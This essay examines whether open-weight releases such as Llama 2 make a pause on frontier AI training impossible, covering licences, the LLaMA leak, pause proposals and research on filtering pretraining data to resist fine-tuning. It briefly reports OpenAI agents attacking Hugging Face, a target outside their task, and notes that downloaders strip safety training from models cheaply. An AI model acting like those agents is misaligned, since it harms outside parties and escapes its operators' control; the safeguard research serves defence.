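# Open-weight language models and the argument that AI development can no longer be paused

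## Llama 2, open weights and what a pause would stop

An open-weight language model is an AI system for reading and writing text whose internal numbers, called weights, anyone may download. Whoever has the weights can run the model on their own machines and change it. In July 2023, Meta published a capable open-weight model called Llama 2. Many people concluded that a pause on AI development had become impossible because too many people had copies for any company or government to stop it. Calls for a pause have continued, and in late 2026 a leading AI company voluntarily delayed training its next model. Whether the downloads rule out a pause depends on what the files contain and what a pause would stop.

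### What is in the download

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. It computes a probability for every token that might come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Most of this computation is multiplication and addition, and the weights, also called parameters, are the numbers it multiplies by. The program that does the arithmetic is fairly short. Whether a model writes working code or gibberish depends almost entirely on the values of its weights.

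The largest version of Llama 2 has 70 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up about 140 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI published in November 2026, has 2.8 trillion. Its files take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes after heavy rounding, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a Chinese trade report, and no home computer with a single consumer graphics card can realistically run it. So being able to download a model doesn't mean being able to run it, and the gap between the two has grown since 2023.

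Developers set a model's weights by training it. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage, the developer feeds the model an enormous body of text, compares its guess at each next token with the actual token, and adjusts all the weights slightly to improve the guess. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), Meta's paper on the model, reports pretraining on 2 trillion tokens of publicly available text. The 70-billion-parameter version took 1,720,320 hours on GPUs, the chips developers use to train such models. A single GPU would have needed about 196 years. The whole family of models took 3,311,616 GPU hours.

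Pretraining produces a model that continues text. Developers then teach it to answer questions, or decline to, through post-training, which means any later training of an existing model. Meta began by fine-tuning the model to imitate 27,540 examples, each a prompt and a good answer written by people. The researchers had found that a small set of careful examples worked better than millions from outside sources.

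Reinforcement learning from human feedback came next. Annotators wrote a prompt, looked at two answers and marked the better one. Meta used more than 1.4 million such comparisons to train reward models, which are separate models that score answers. If *r*₁ is the score of the preferred answer and *r*₂ is the score of the other, training reduces −log σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂), where σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. This quantity is small when the preferred answer scores well above the rejected one. Meta also refined the formula to favor a wider margin where annotators had marked a strong preference. It then had the chat model generate several answers to each prompt, kept the one with the highest score and trained the model on it. In the last rounds, it added a second algorithm that adjusts the weights more continuously.

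Only the 70-billion-parameter model generated answers for that selection step. Meta trained the smaller chat models on the large model's best answers, which passed some of its ability on to them. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and Meta's licence restricts it.

Anyone who downloads the weights gets the result of all these stages without paying for them. Touvron and colleagues count this as a benefit, since other companies need not repeat the pretraining. Downloaders can also do further post-training of their own.

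The weights of a closed model stay on machines run by its developer or a hosting company, and customers send text over the internet and get text back. The developer can filter requests, keep records, cut off a customer, and change or withdraw the model. It has no such control over a copy that someone has downloaded and runs themselves. The same model can be available both ways. Llama 2 could be downloaded, but Microsoft and Amazon also offered it through their cloud services from the day of its release.

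### The Llama 2 release

Meta announced Llama 2 on 18 July 2023 and published models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, each in a pretrained and a chat version. It had also trained a 34-billion-parameter model and included the test results in its paper, but it withheld the weights because it had not had time to red-team the model enough. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a model to find out what harmful output it will produce. More than 350 people had helped red-team the Llama 2 models. Over several rounds, the number of prompts per tester per hour that drew a forbidden answer from the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 1.8 to 0.45.

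Meta released Llama 2 more broadly than its predecessor. The first LLaMA went to selected researchers in February 2023 and soon leaked (OpenUK, *Meta and Microsoft Unveil the Next Generation of ‘Llama’*, 2023). Its licence excluded commercial use. Llama 2 was free for both research and commercial use, with conditions. To download the files from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, users had to give Meta their contact details and accept the *Llama 2 Community License Agreement*.

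Two terms of the Llama 2 licence drew most of the attention. One required a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the release to request a separate licence, which Meta could refuse. Because the count applies to that month only, the clause affects only firms that were already that large in June 2023. The other term bars users from using Llama 2 or its output "to improve any other large language model", apart from Llama 2 and its derivatives. Distilling Llama 2 into a rival's model therefore breaches the agreement. Meta may end the licence of anyone in breach, who must then delete the files, but Meta relies on them to do so.

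Meta called Llama 2 open source, and many people objected. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition, rules out licences that discriminate against persons, groups or fields of activity. The 700-million-user clause appears to discriminate against a group, and Meta's use policy, which excludes military work among other things, against fields of activity. Nathan Lambert, then a research scientist at Hugging Face, told Fortune (2023) that Llama 2 was "not a fully open source system", but acknowledged that it was far more open than other releases. He guessed that Meta had studied its competitors and wanted some control over who used the model and for what.

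Meta distributed Llama 2's weights and code but not the 2 trillion tokens of training data, so nobody outside the company can repeat the pretraining or check exactly what went into it. Most publishers of weights do the same. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares sixteen notable open releases and finds none that came with the data recipe the definition requires. Fuller releases exist, and Mozilla cites a Swiss public consortium that published weights, data and training code together.

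The dispute over the term "open source" matters less to the pause argument than to programmers, because people can run a model or train it further even if its training data is unpublished and its licence is not an approved open-source one. But without that data, an open-weight release gives people a finished model without the means to make its successor from scratch.

Meta (2023) gave two main reasons for publishing Llama 2. Businesses and researchers would get tools they could not afford to build, and the models would become safer because thousands of outsiders would test them and find problems for Meta to fix. The Llama 2 paper adds that spreading expertise speeds up progress and gives small firms a more equal chance. The safety argument seems stronger for finding faults than for fixing them, since a fix helps only the people who download the new version. The license also bans using Llama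 2 to improve other language models, which suggests that Meta was thinking about its competitors as well as the public.

With Llama 2, Meta published a good model about one generation behind the best. Touvron and colleagues compared the 70-billion-parameter version with the OpenAI models of the day. On MMLU, a broad test of school and university knowledge, it scored 68.9, close to GPT-3.5's 70.0 and far below GPT-4's 86.4. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scored 56.8 to GPT-4's 92.0, and on the programming test HumanEval it scored 29.9 to GPT-4's 67.0.

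### What the 2023 letter asked for

Four months earlier, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, had published the best-known call for a pause. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include all the key actors, and that governments should impose it if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Laboratories and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols, and independent auditors would check that developers followed them. By 29 March the letter had more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak (Fortune, 2023), and by 5 May it had 27,565.

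The signatories asked for a pause only on training models more powerful than GPT-4, not on AI development in general. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) repeats this point and says that existing products could stay on the market and most research could continue. It describes the target as a very small pool of developers able to train anything larger than GPT-4. To make "more powerful" measurable, it suggests a compute threshold, so that the pause would apply only to training runs above a set amount of computation, which developers count in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). It also responds to the worry that other countries would catch up, saying that six months is too short for that.

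Llama 2 came out within the six months that the proposed pause would have covered, but its release would not have broken the signatories' terms. By Meta's own figures, it performed well below GPT-4, and the letter did not ask developers to withhold the weights of weaker models, although it did call for systems to track model leaks. If the release made a pause impossible, it did so indirectly, through what other people might build with the weights. The institute's case depended on there being few capable developers, which people doubted once anyone could start from a pretrained model.

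### Four things a pause can mean

Much of the disagreement since then comes from people using one word for different proposals.

A single company may pause its own training, as Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has done in a modest way. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted the time to improve the security of the company's weights and the alignment of its models (how well their behaviour matches what people intend), and that more than 100 technical employees were moving to projects such as alignment. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company also introduced a 14-day wait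 before it uses a new model to improve later ones. The delay does not stop customers from using the current models or competitors from training new ones.

That freedom is the usual objection to a pause. David Manheim's *What's in a Pause?* (2023), a contribution to an online debate, argued that a halt by one company or country lacks credibility without assurances, probably does little about the wider race, and gives an advantage to the least responsible developers. These arguments would hold equally well if every model were closed.

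A single country could pause AI development by forbidding its developers to train models beyond some level. Such a law would be more enforceable than a company's promise, but harder to enforce abroad. An American pause could bind Anthropic, Google and OpenAI while leaving Moonshot, in Beijing, free to continue.

Governments may also agree on an international halt above a compute threshold. Manheim thought this was the only kind worth discussing, but he did not think anyone could monitor or enforce an immediate one in 2023. He wanted every country to pass laws that would, from 2025, ban training or deploying any system larger than GPT-4 unless an international body had reviewed it. One reader, Zach Stein-Perlman, replied that when his friends spoke of a government-enforced pause, they mostly meant a limit on training compute. Another, Lukas Gloor, explained that people can measure compute,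 two parties cannot use the same chips at once, and governments can restrict access to them, none of which is true of software. Such a halt would not affect anything under the threshold, including the use of models that people have already downloaded.

Developers may also halt releases but keep training. Manheim suspected that a voluntary six-month pause would be a smokescreen, with companies continuing their work and only slightly delaying their products. Meta, for example, trained a 34-billion-parameter model but did not release it. Under a general halt to releases, developers could keep building more capable models without outsiders being able to see their progress.

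Open weights affect some of these proposals more than others. One determined publisher can break a halt to releases. Publishing models below a training threshold, however many, does not break a halt to training above it, unless people can use those models to cross the threshold or to reach the same capability with less compute. The Llama 2 argument has to rule out this second kind of halt, which is the one the letter described. Training beyond a stated level would stop for a set time or until certain conditions were met, while existing models stayed in use.

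### Who publishes open weights in late 2026

Llama 2 trailed the best closed model of its day by a wide margin, and nobody looking for a strong model to download would choose it now. It still matters as a precedent for releasing open weights, though Meta is no longer the leading company that does so.

In early December 2026, the leading developer of open-weight models is Moonshot. It offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a paid service from 23 October and released the weights on 4 November. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranks it first among open-weight models on an index built to compare models over time, about three months behind the closed frontier. Like Llama 2's licence, its licence is free but sets conditions based on size. A company that sells access to the model and takes in more than $20 million a year needs an agreement with Moonshot, and products with more than 100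 million monthly users must display the model's name, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

The leading American open-weight model on the same index is Amazon's Ergo, published on 1 December. Amazon (2026) reports that Ergo beats Kimi K3.1 Pro on a private set of software tasks from Amazon's own businesses but loses to it on the coding benchmark DeepSWE. The first result is weak evidence because it comes from the seller. Amazon also compares Ergo with other open-weight models, including GLM 5.3 from China, Mistral Large 4 from France, and Meta's Muse Spark Open. Mistral had released its weights in the same week as Moonshot, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*.

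Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all launched new closed flagship models in November. The Chinese company Alibaba also launched a closed flagship, Qwen4-Max, on 16 November. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists it, like the American models, as available only through its developer's service.

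## The argument, premise by premise

The argument is that it is too late to pause AI development because model weights are already public. It has four premises.

1. The recall premise: nobody can take weights back once a developer has released them.
2. The building premise: anyone who holds the weights can carry AI development forward.
3. The monitoring premise: nobody can see that work or stop it.
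4. The catch-up premise: the work would match or overtake whatever a pause held back.

The conclusion is that a pause cannot work.

### What each premise contributes

Not much follows from the recall premise alone. Someone who only wants to stop the next big training run can accept it in full, because a pause like the one in the 2023 letter wouldn't require anyone to give up Llama 2. The premise matters more to a government that wants to take a model out of use. In 2026 Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks to comply with American export controls (Fortune, 2026). No order to Meta could have suspended the downloaded copies of Llama 2.

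The building premise matters more, and the word "development" makes it ambiguous. A shop that runs a downloaded model to answer customers' emails is using it. A hospital that fine-tunes the model on its own notes is adapting it. Neither has trained a model more capable than the best existing ones, which is what a pause forbids. The premise is obviously true of use and, for people with the hardware, mostly true of adaptation, but the conclusion requires it to be true of training stronger models. An example of someone fine-tuning a model on a laptop therefore doesn't show that nobody can stop the next frontier training run.

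These activities overlap. Enough cheap adaptations might together produce a stronger model. AI systems also now help to build their own successors. Amodei (2026) said in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that this process, called recursive self-improvement, was starting to happen across the industry. A group that uses a downloaded model to write code for its own training project is both using the model and developing AI. But it still has to obtain the chips for that project separately.

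Detecting AI development and stopping it are separate problems, which the monitoring premise conflates. The American government knows that Moonshot trains models in Beijing but has no direct way to forbid it. A student who fine-tunes a model in a bedroom is subject to local law, but the police are unlikely to find out. Diplomacy might help with Moonshot but not with the student. Plenty of other work would be visible but legal, because it would fall below whatever compute threshold the pause set.

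The catch-up premise is about how quickly outsiders would match the leading developers. Suppose a pause holds the leaders back by *T* months, and outsiders working from released weights would reach a given level of capability *L* months after the leaders would have reached it without a pause. The pause then delays that capability by the smaller of *T* and *L*. For example, if *T* is twelve and *L* is nine, the delay is nine months. The pause fails to delay the capability only if *L* is close to zero, so it is not enough to show that outsiders will catch up eventually. *L* also isn't simply today's gap between open and closed models, because outsiders learn from the leaders and would have less to learn from during a pause.

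### Impossible, pointless or costlier

People who say that a pause cannot work may mean that it is impossible, that it is pointless, or that open weights would increase its drawbacks and shorten it. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

The claim that a pause is impossible means that somebody will train a model past whatever limit governments set. It depends on the monitoring premise and on the strictest version of the building premise. It does not depend on the catch-up premise, because one hidden training run past the limit would break the pause even if the resulting model were mediocre. The claim would fail if such training were shown to require equipment that few people own and inspectors can find, or if an agreement demonstrably held among everyone with that equipment. The recall premise matters less here, because a group able to train past the frontier may not need an open-weight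 model such as Llama 2.

The words "no longer" imply that a pause was possible before July 2023 and that Meta's release of a model that month made it impossible. This is wrong if rivalry between companies or countries had already ruled out a pause.

Someone can call a pause pointless and still accept that the big developers might really stop. Their argument is that the capabilities those developers held back would appear elsewhere at about the same time, which depends almost entirely on the catch-up premise. Developers elsewhere could publish everything they do, as long as they reached the same capability with less compute than the rule covered. Evidence that open models stay well behind a stationary frontier, or slow down when there is nothing new to copy, would defeat this argument. The past record is hard for either side to use as evidence, because outsiders have so far chased a frontier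 that was moving and that they could learn from.

A more modest claim is that a pause could still happen and gain time, but governments would have to watch more people and would have less time before outsiders caught up. Weak versions of the premises are enough to support this claim: some people with the weights can do some useful work, and some of that work will go unseen. Refuting it would require showing that released weights affect neither the difficulty of enforcement nor the length of the delay, which seems unlikely. But a supporter of a pause can accept the claim too. The remaining question is how much harder a pause would be to enforce and how much less time it would gain.

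### Who has argued what

No published source appears to set out the full argument that a pause is now impossible. Its parts have been in print since 2023, mostly in support of other conclusions.

Several of these premises come from a leaked Google memo that predates Llama 2. Luke Sernau, a senior Google engineer, circulated it internally in early April 2023, according to Fortune (2023). Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the text on 4 May as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* and added that they disagreed with it. Sernau was writing about the first LLaMA, whose weights had leaked in March. Within weeks, outsiders had taught it to follow instructions and made it run on a MacBook. He credited much of this progress to low-rank adaptation, a way of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a far smaller set of corrections, at a cost of about $100 for popular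 model sizes. Because people can stack these corrections, he expected many small improvements to overtake the giant models Google was training from scratch.

That combines the building premise and the catch-up premise. Sernau also thought it impractical to prosecute individuals for breaking a licence. He wrote that Google and OpenAI's control over how people used their models "is a fiction", since anyone with a forbidden purpose could use a free model instead. He added that open-source alternatives "can and will eventually eclipse" OpenAI unless OpenAI changed its stance. He concluded that Google should publish some small models and work with the outsiders. This was business advice, and he was not asking whether governments could stop large training runs.

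Sernau's evidence that open models were catching up was weaker than he made it sound. Vicuna, a model with 13 billion parameters that cost $300 to train, had supposedly reached parity with Google's chatbot Bard, but GPT-4 had done the grading, and Sernau called the method suspect. Vicuna's makers had also trained it on conversations with ChatGPT that users had posted online. In a test of another model, Koala, against ChatGPT, people preferred Koala or had no preference more than half the time, but ChatGPT was still slightly ahead. Many of these projects started from weights that Meta had paid to pretrain. Outsiders had quickly and cheaply adapted an existing model to chat about as well as a leading product, but they had not trained a stronger model than the leaders had. The best open models of late 2026 come from companies such as Moonshot and Amazon, rather than from one person working for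 an evening on a laptop, as Sernau described.

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, made a different claim of inevitability on BBC radio on 19 July 2023, the day after the Llama 2 release. The Irish Times' *Talk of AI dangers has 'run ahead of the technology'* (2023) reports his reply to Dame Wendy Hall, co-chair of the British government's AI review. Hall had said nobody could regulate Meta's model and compared its release to giving people a template for a nuclear bomb. Clegg called this "complete hyperbole". He said firms were not at a "T-junction" where they could choose whether to open-source, because others were already releasing models all the time.

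Clegg was defending one more release by pointing to all the others, and he left open whether governments could stop frontier training. His other main point was that the models Meta was releasing were "quite stupid" in many ways and far short of the systems people feared. That counts against the catch-up premise. Hall, who was alarmed by Llama 2, came closer than Clegg to arguing that AI development can no longer be paused.

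The debate Manheim contributed to ran on the Effective Altruism Forum in September 2023. Nora Belrose's case against a pause has the most comments (167) of the posts listed in the forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)*. She thought a global pause unlikely because countries would gain so much by refusing to sign or by cheating, not because model weights had already been downloaded.

Most of Belrose's essay is about the harm a pause would do. Alignment researchers would have to test their ideas on models no stronger than GPT-4, so they would learn less. Hardware would keep improving, and if the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, it grows sixteenfold in ten. When the pause ended, developers could use all the added power at once, and capabilities might jump dangerously. Some work would move underground or to countries with looser rules. She also feared that a world authority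 strong enough to enforce a pause could turn into a permanent tyranny.

Two of her points are relevant to open weights, although she did not make the connection. Existing models become more capable as chips get cheaper, because they can try more ideas and check their work, and this would apply to downloaded models too. Enforcement also becomes harder each year as training hardware gets cheaper and smaller. Both points suggest that a pause would become less effective over time, but neither shows that a pause cannot begin.

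By the summer of 2026, some opponents of restrictions on Chinese open models were arguing that it was too late to impose them. Foundation Capital, a venture capital firm whose start-ups benefit from such models, put this bluntly in its essay *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*: "The cat is out of the bag." The firm argued that nobody can recall an open model, that its use is harder to monitor, and that the US government cannot stop Chinese labs from publishing more. Someone could accept all of this and still favour a halt to frontier training, which the essay does not discuss.

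Foundation Capital also attributed some of China's progress to the advantage of going second, because once a leading laboratory releases a model, others can study what worked and reproduce it more cheaply. The firm insisted that Chinese laboratories do more than copy. But to the extent that they do copy, they would slow down if the leading laboratories stopped advancing, which makes the catch-up premise harder to believe.

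In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes developers can build it safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supports stronger measures, took him to mean a pause by America or by Anthropic that China did not join. Mowshowitz wanted him to say whether he would favour a pause that included everyone.

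Amodei also thinks the 2023 call for a pause made little sense, but his reason is unrelated to enforcement. He argued that researchers would not have known what to do with the time, because the models of the day were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones. By September 2026 he had come to believe that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, since current models were well worth studying. This also weakens Belrose's first objection, at least for a pause that starts now, because researchers would no longer be limited to studying GPT-4.

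### What companies halted in 2026

If the claim is that nobody can pause any AI training, it is false, because OpenAI paused some of its own in 2026. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a target unrelated to their task. At the end of that month, Mowshowitz wrote in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the company had at least partly halted work to deal with misalignment. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks, and it restarted its largest planned run on 28 August. In September it announced a wider pause covering its most capable models, to last until it was confident of further safeguards.

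Anthropic's delay to its next pretraining run was still in force in early December. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), no incident prompted the delay, and the company will extend it if security has not improved enough by January. Smaller research projects are continuing, which will make up some of the lost time. Anthropic has also begun to require restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive training, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

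Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical post on the blog Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. The company had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" on 26 October, in the filing for its stock market listing. The blogger accepts that something was delayed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But Anthropic released new models on 22 September and 9 November, so a customer could easily have missed the delay.

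Many people inside the laboratories want something broader. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter to the American government, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) put the count at 1,324 on 2 August. Anthropic's staff supplied a little under half of the early signatures. The signatories warn that automated research could speed up AI progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They want Washington to support work with other countries on technical and political tools for deliberately slowing the leading developers, but they do not ask anyone to slow down yet.

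The signatories concede that the world lacks those tools today, but they think people can build them, so they evidently don't believe that Llama 2 had made a pause impossible three years earlier. OpenAI endorsed the letter and said it hoped to develop the tools with other laboratories and "the open-source community", so it evidently did not think that community's existence would make the work impossible. They could all be wrong, since knowing how to train a model does not make someone an expert on enforcing a treaty.

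Amodei, who signed the letter, followed it in September with a three-step plan. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He wrote that pacing does not mean halting model training.

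He rejects a pause, but his November proposals come close to one. Mynavi News reports that he wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. He also wants the authorities to be able to block the training of a model whose safeguards fall short of its capabilities. A ban on training until the developer meets a condition is a pause, even if it applies to one company at a time.

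These steps leave open whether everyone could stop together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the laboratories' situation to a prisoner's dilemma. In such a dilemma, every laboratory might prefer that all of them slow down, but each does better by carrying on whatever the others do, so they all carry on. Anthropic did slow down alone. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a mocking account of the November essay, quotes Amodei as calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic cannot stop the frontier from advancing by delaying its own next model. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

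The way out of a prisoner's dilemma is an agreement that each party can check. In a 4 September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), state lawmakers called on the laboratories to set one up. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed Amodei's September plan. But President Trump refused a slowdown, and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI development.

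In Anthropic's July statement on open-weight models, a reply to an industry letter supporting them, Amodei himself wrote that safety testing would have to include China to be effective. He thought Chinese cooperation might be possible, since China also has an interest in preventing biological weapons made with AI.

Even if the large developers and their governments agreed to stop, the agreement might not restrain others who have copies of the released weights.

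## Whether released weights can be taken back

An early test of whether released weights can be recalled came in March 2023, when Meta tried to get the first LLaMA off the internet. Conditions for a recall are unlikely to be much more favourable than they were then.

### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. It let researchers at universities, government agencies and non-governmental organisations apply for the files rather than posting them publicly. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the whole set on the message board 4chan, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which people downloading a file also share pieces of it with each other.

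The four models total about 236 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which a home connection of 100 megabits per second can download in a little over five hours. gHacks' *Brace for impact* reproduces a 4 March post by a user who had found a link, finished the download and was running the smallest model in about 22 gigabytes of graphics memory. The best gaming card of the time had 24 gigabytes. The model was meant for approved researchers, but it reached this user in eight days.

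Meta did not deny the leak. Its spokesperson told Vice that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process", as Boughedda reported for Investing.com. Vice also reported that Meta seemed to be filing takedown requests, which are demands that a website remove material for infringing copyright. Meta sent one such request, which is public, on 20 March to GitHub, the main site for sharing program code, where users publish projects in folders called repositories and can copy each other's. Meta alleged that all or most of the copies of a repository infringed as much as the original, and GitHub (2023) applied the request to the entire network of 403 repositories.

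One letter was enough to remove 403 repositories because GitHub runs a central service and keeps a record of who copied what from whom. BitTorrent has no central service, so Meta would have had to find every computer that held the files. About two weeks after the letter, Luke Sernau told his colleagues at Google how much outsiders had already done with the model.

After the original LLaMA weights leaked, Meta could not get them back, even though it owned them, had never allowed public copies and objected quickly. Its legal position would be weaker with Llama 2, because the Llama 2 licence lets users copy and share the weights. The leak also shows why approving recipients one by one gives little protection once they have the files, since any one of them can make the files public.

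### Why removal reduces access without ending it

A developer can enforce a licence only against people it can identify and take to court. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from a Brussels think tank, gives the example of Meta's open-weight models, which were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes although the licence explicitly forbade it.

A takedown request can get a file removed from its host, but it doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) accept that withdrawing a service can make a model much less accessible, but they know of no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they have. They report that gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, is downloaded from Hugging Face over 3 million times a month.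 Many of those downloads are probably automated or repeated, but if even one in a thousand left a lasting copy, there would be over 3,000 new copies every month.

Casper and colleagues say that sites such as Hugging Face can also struggle to identify models that break the sites' rules, partly because they host so many. Researchers have developed statistical tests for whether one model was derived from another, which would help a host catch renamed or altered copies of a withdrawn model. The tests require access to the model being checked, so a host can't use them to find copies on private hard drives.

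Removing a released model can still greatly reduce its total use, because most people get a model from wherever it is easiest to find, and a large company will probably stop using one that its lawyers call illegal. But removal deters casual and law-abiding users first and determined ones last, so it may do very little about the few users a government is most worried about.

### What the developer gives up

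In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model used in ChatGPT. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous one. Casper and colleagues contrast this with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, whose release OpenAI could not have reversed, even by publishing a better version later.

The developer also can no longer see how people use the model, and researchers struggle even to estimate how widely a model has spread. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models recognises the problem, according to Özcan and colleagues. It encourages developers of open-weight models to focus on safeguards before release, documentation and telling users about the risks.

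Downloaders can also remove the safeguards a developer added in post-training. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face already hosts thousands of models altered this way.

This makes the tests that a developer runs before release very important. In July 2025 OpenAI delayed gpt-oss to run more tests. It trained a version to perform malicious tasks under controlled conditions, concluded that the model was no more dangerous than others already available, and published it. Casper and colleagues know of no other leading open-weight model whose developer reported a test like this before release. Petropoulos and colleagues note that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations.

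A developer that releases a model in stages can still withdraw it for a while. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a paid service for twelve days before it published the weights, and could have changed its mind during that time. Casper and colleagues discuss some technical ways to prolong this stage. A developer could give users most of the model and keep the remaining layers on its own server, but the two parts would have to exchange data constantly, which is slow, and users might manage to reconstruct the missing part. It could lock the model to special secure chips, which few people have. Or it could distribute the model in encrypted form, but existing methods are practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, roughly a thousandth of the size of the largest Llama 2. None of these is an open-weight release in the usual sense, because the user cannot run the whole model independently,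 and the developer can withdraw the model only as long as that remains true.

### Safeguards meant to survive release

Because a developer cannot take back a released model, some researchers have tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of it from the start. In the best-known attempt, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological weapons from the pretraining data, and used fairly harmless biology questions as a stand-in for the knowledge they wanted to keep out.

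Their filter has two stages. A keyword search first lets through every document with fewer than two terms from a blocklist, about 92 per cent of the pretraining documents. A small language model, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, then classifies the rest. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation used for training. In the strictest version, they skipped the second stage and removed every document the keyword search had flagged.

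The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. Some were trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. On the harder form of the biology test, the filtered models did about as well as random guessing, with no measurable loss on unrelated tests. The researchers next tried to restore the missing knowledge through further training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times what the best post-training safeguards had withstood.

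It is a large improvement on a very low starting point. The 300 million tokens are less than a thousandth of the amount used to pretrain the models, and O'Brien and colleagues say the amount is not very large in absolute terms. They thought good training data would be the harder thing to obtain, since the documents and questions they used had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to assemble. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, later estimated that someone who already had suitable data and the necessary skill could reverse the safeguard for less than $100 of computing.

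The evidence is also limited because the models were weak for their size and the tests were multiple-choice questions about one subject. A filtered model could still answer questions about material it had never learned when given the relevant passage, which is a serious gap now that many AI systems can search the web. Filtering seems to work much better for specialised facts than for general tendencies such as producing abusive text. Casper and colleagues add that another group found filtering ineffective for gpt-oss, so how developers filter may matter a lot.

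Maiwald and colleagues later tested data filtering on protein language models, which learn from the sequences of amino acids in proteins instead of from text. They trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters and left viral proteins out of the training data. Filtering made the models worse on viral proteins but left their performance on other proteins about the same, and the effect was greater in larger models. But further training restored the lost ability, at a cost of about $80 for the largest model.

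Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went beyond filtering and trained against the unwanted knowledge during pretraining, using medicine as a harmless stand-in. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on medical documents, making the model slightly worse at predicting them. In their largest model, with about 1 billion parameters, recovering the lost performance on medical text took more than 20 times as much further training as it did after filtering alone. In their smallest, it took about three times as much, so the method may work better as models grow. Recovery still took only about 2 million tokens, roughly one ten-thousandth of the text used to pretrain the model.

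Researchers also dispute why filtering seemed to work. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that the resistance measured in *Deep Ignorance* may have little or nothing to do with the missing data, because the unfiltered model could be made to appear just as resistant with little effort. If that is right, the most encouraging result in the field is weaker than it seemed.

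None of this work makes it possible to recall released weights. At best it changes what future releases make permanently available, and it cannot affect models that are already out. It also targets misuse of particular knowledge, whereas people who think open weights make a pause impossible worry that outsiders will use the weights to develop AI further. To prevent that, a developer would have to leave out much of what a model knows about programming and mathematics, and few customers would want the resulting model.

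### Who can run the files

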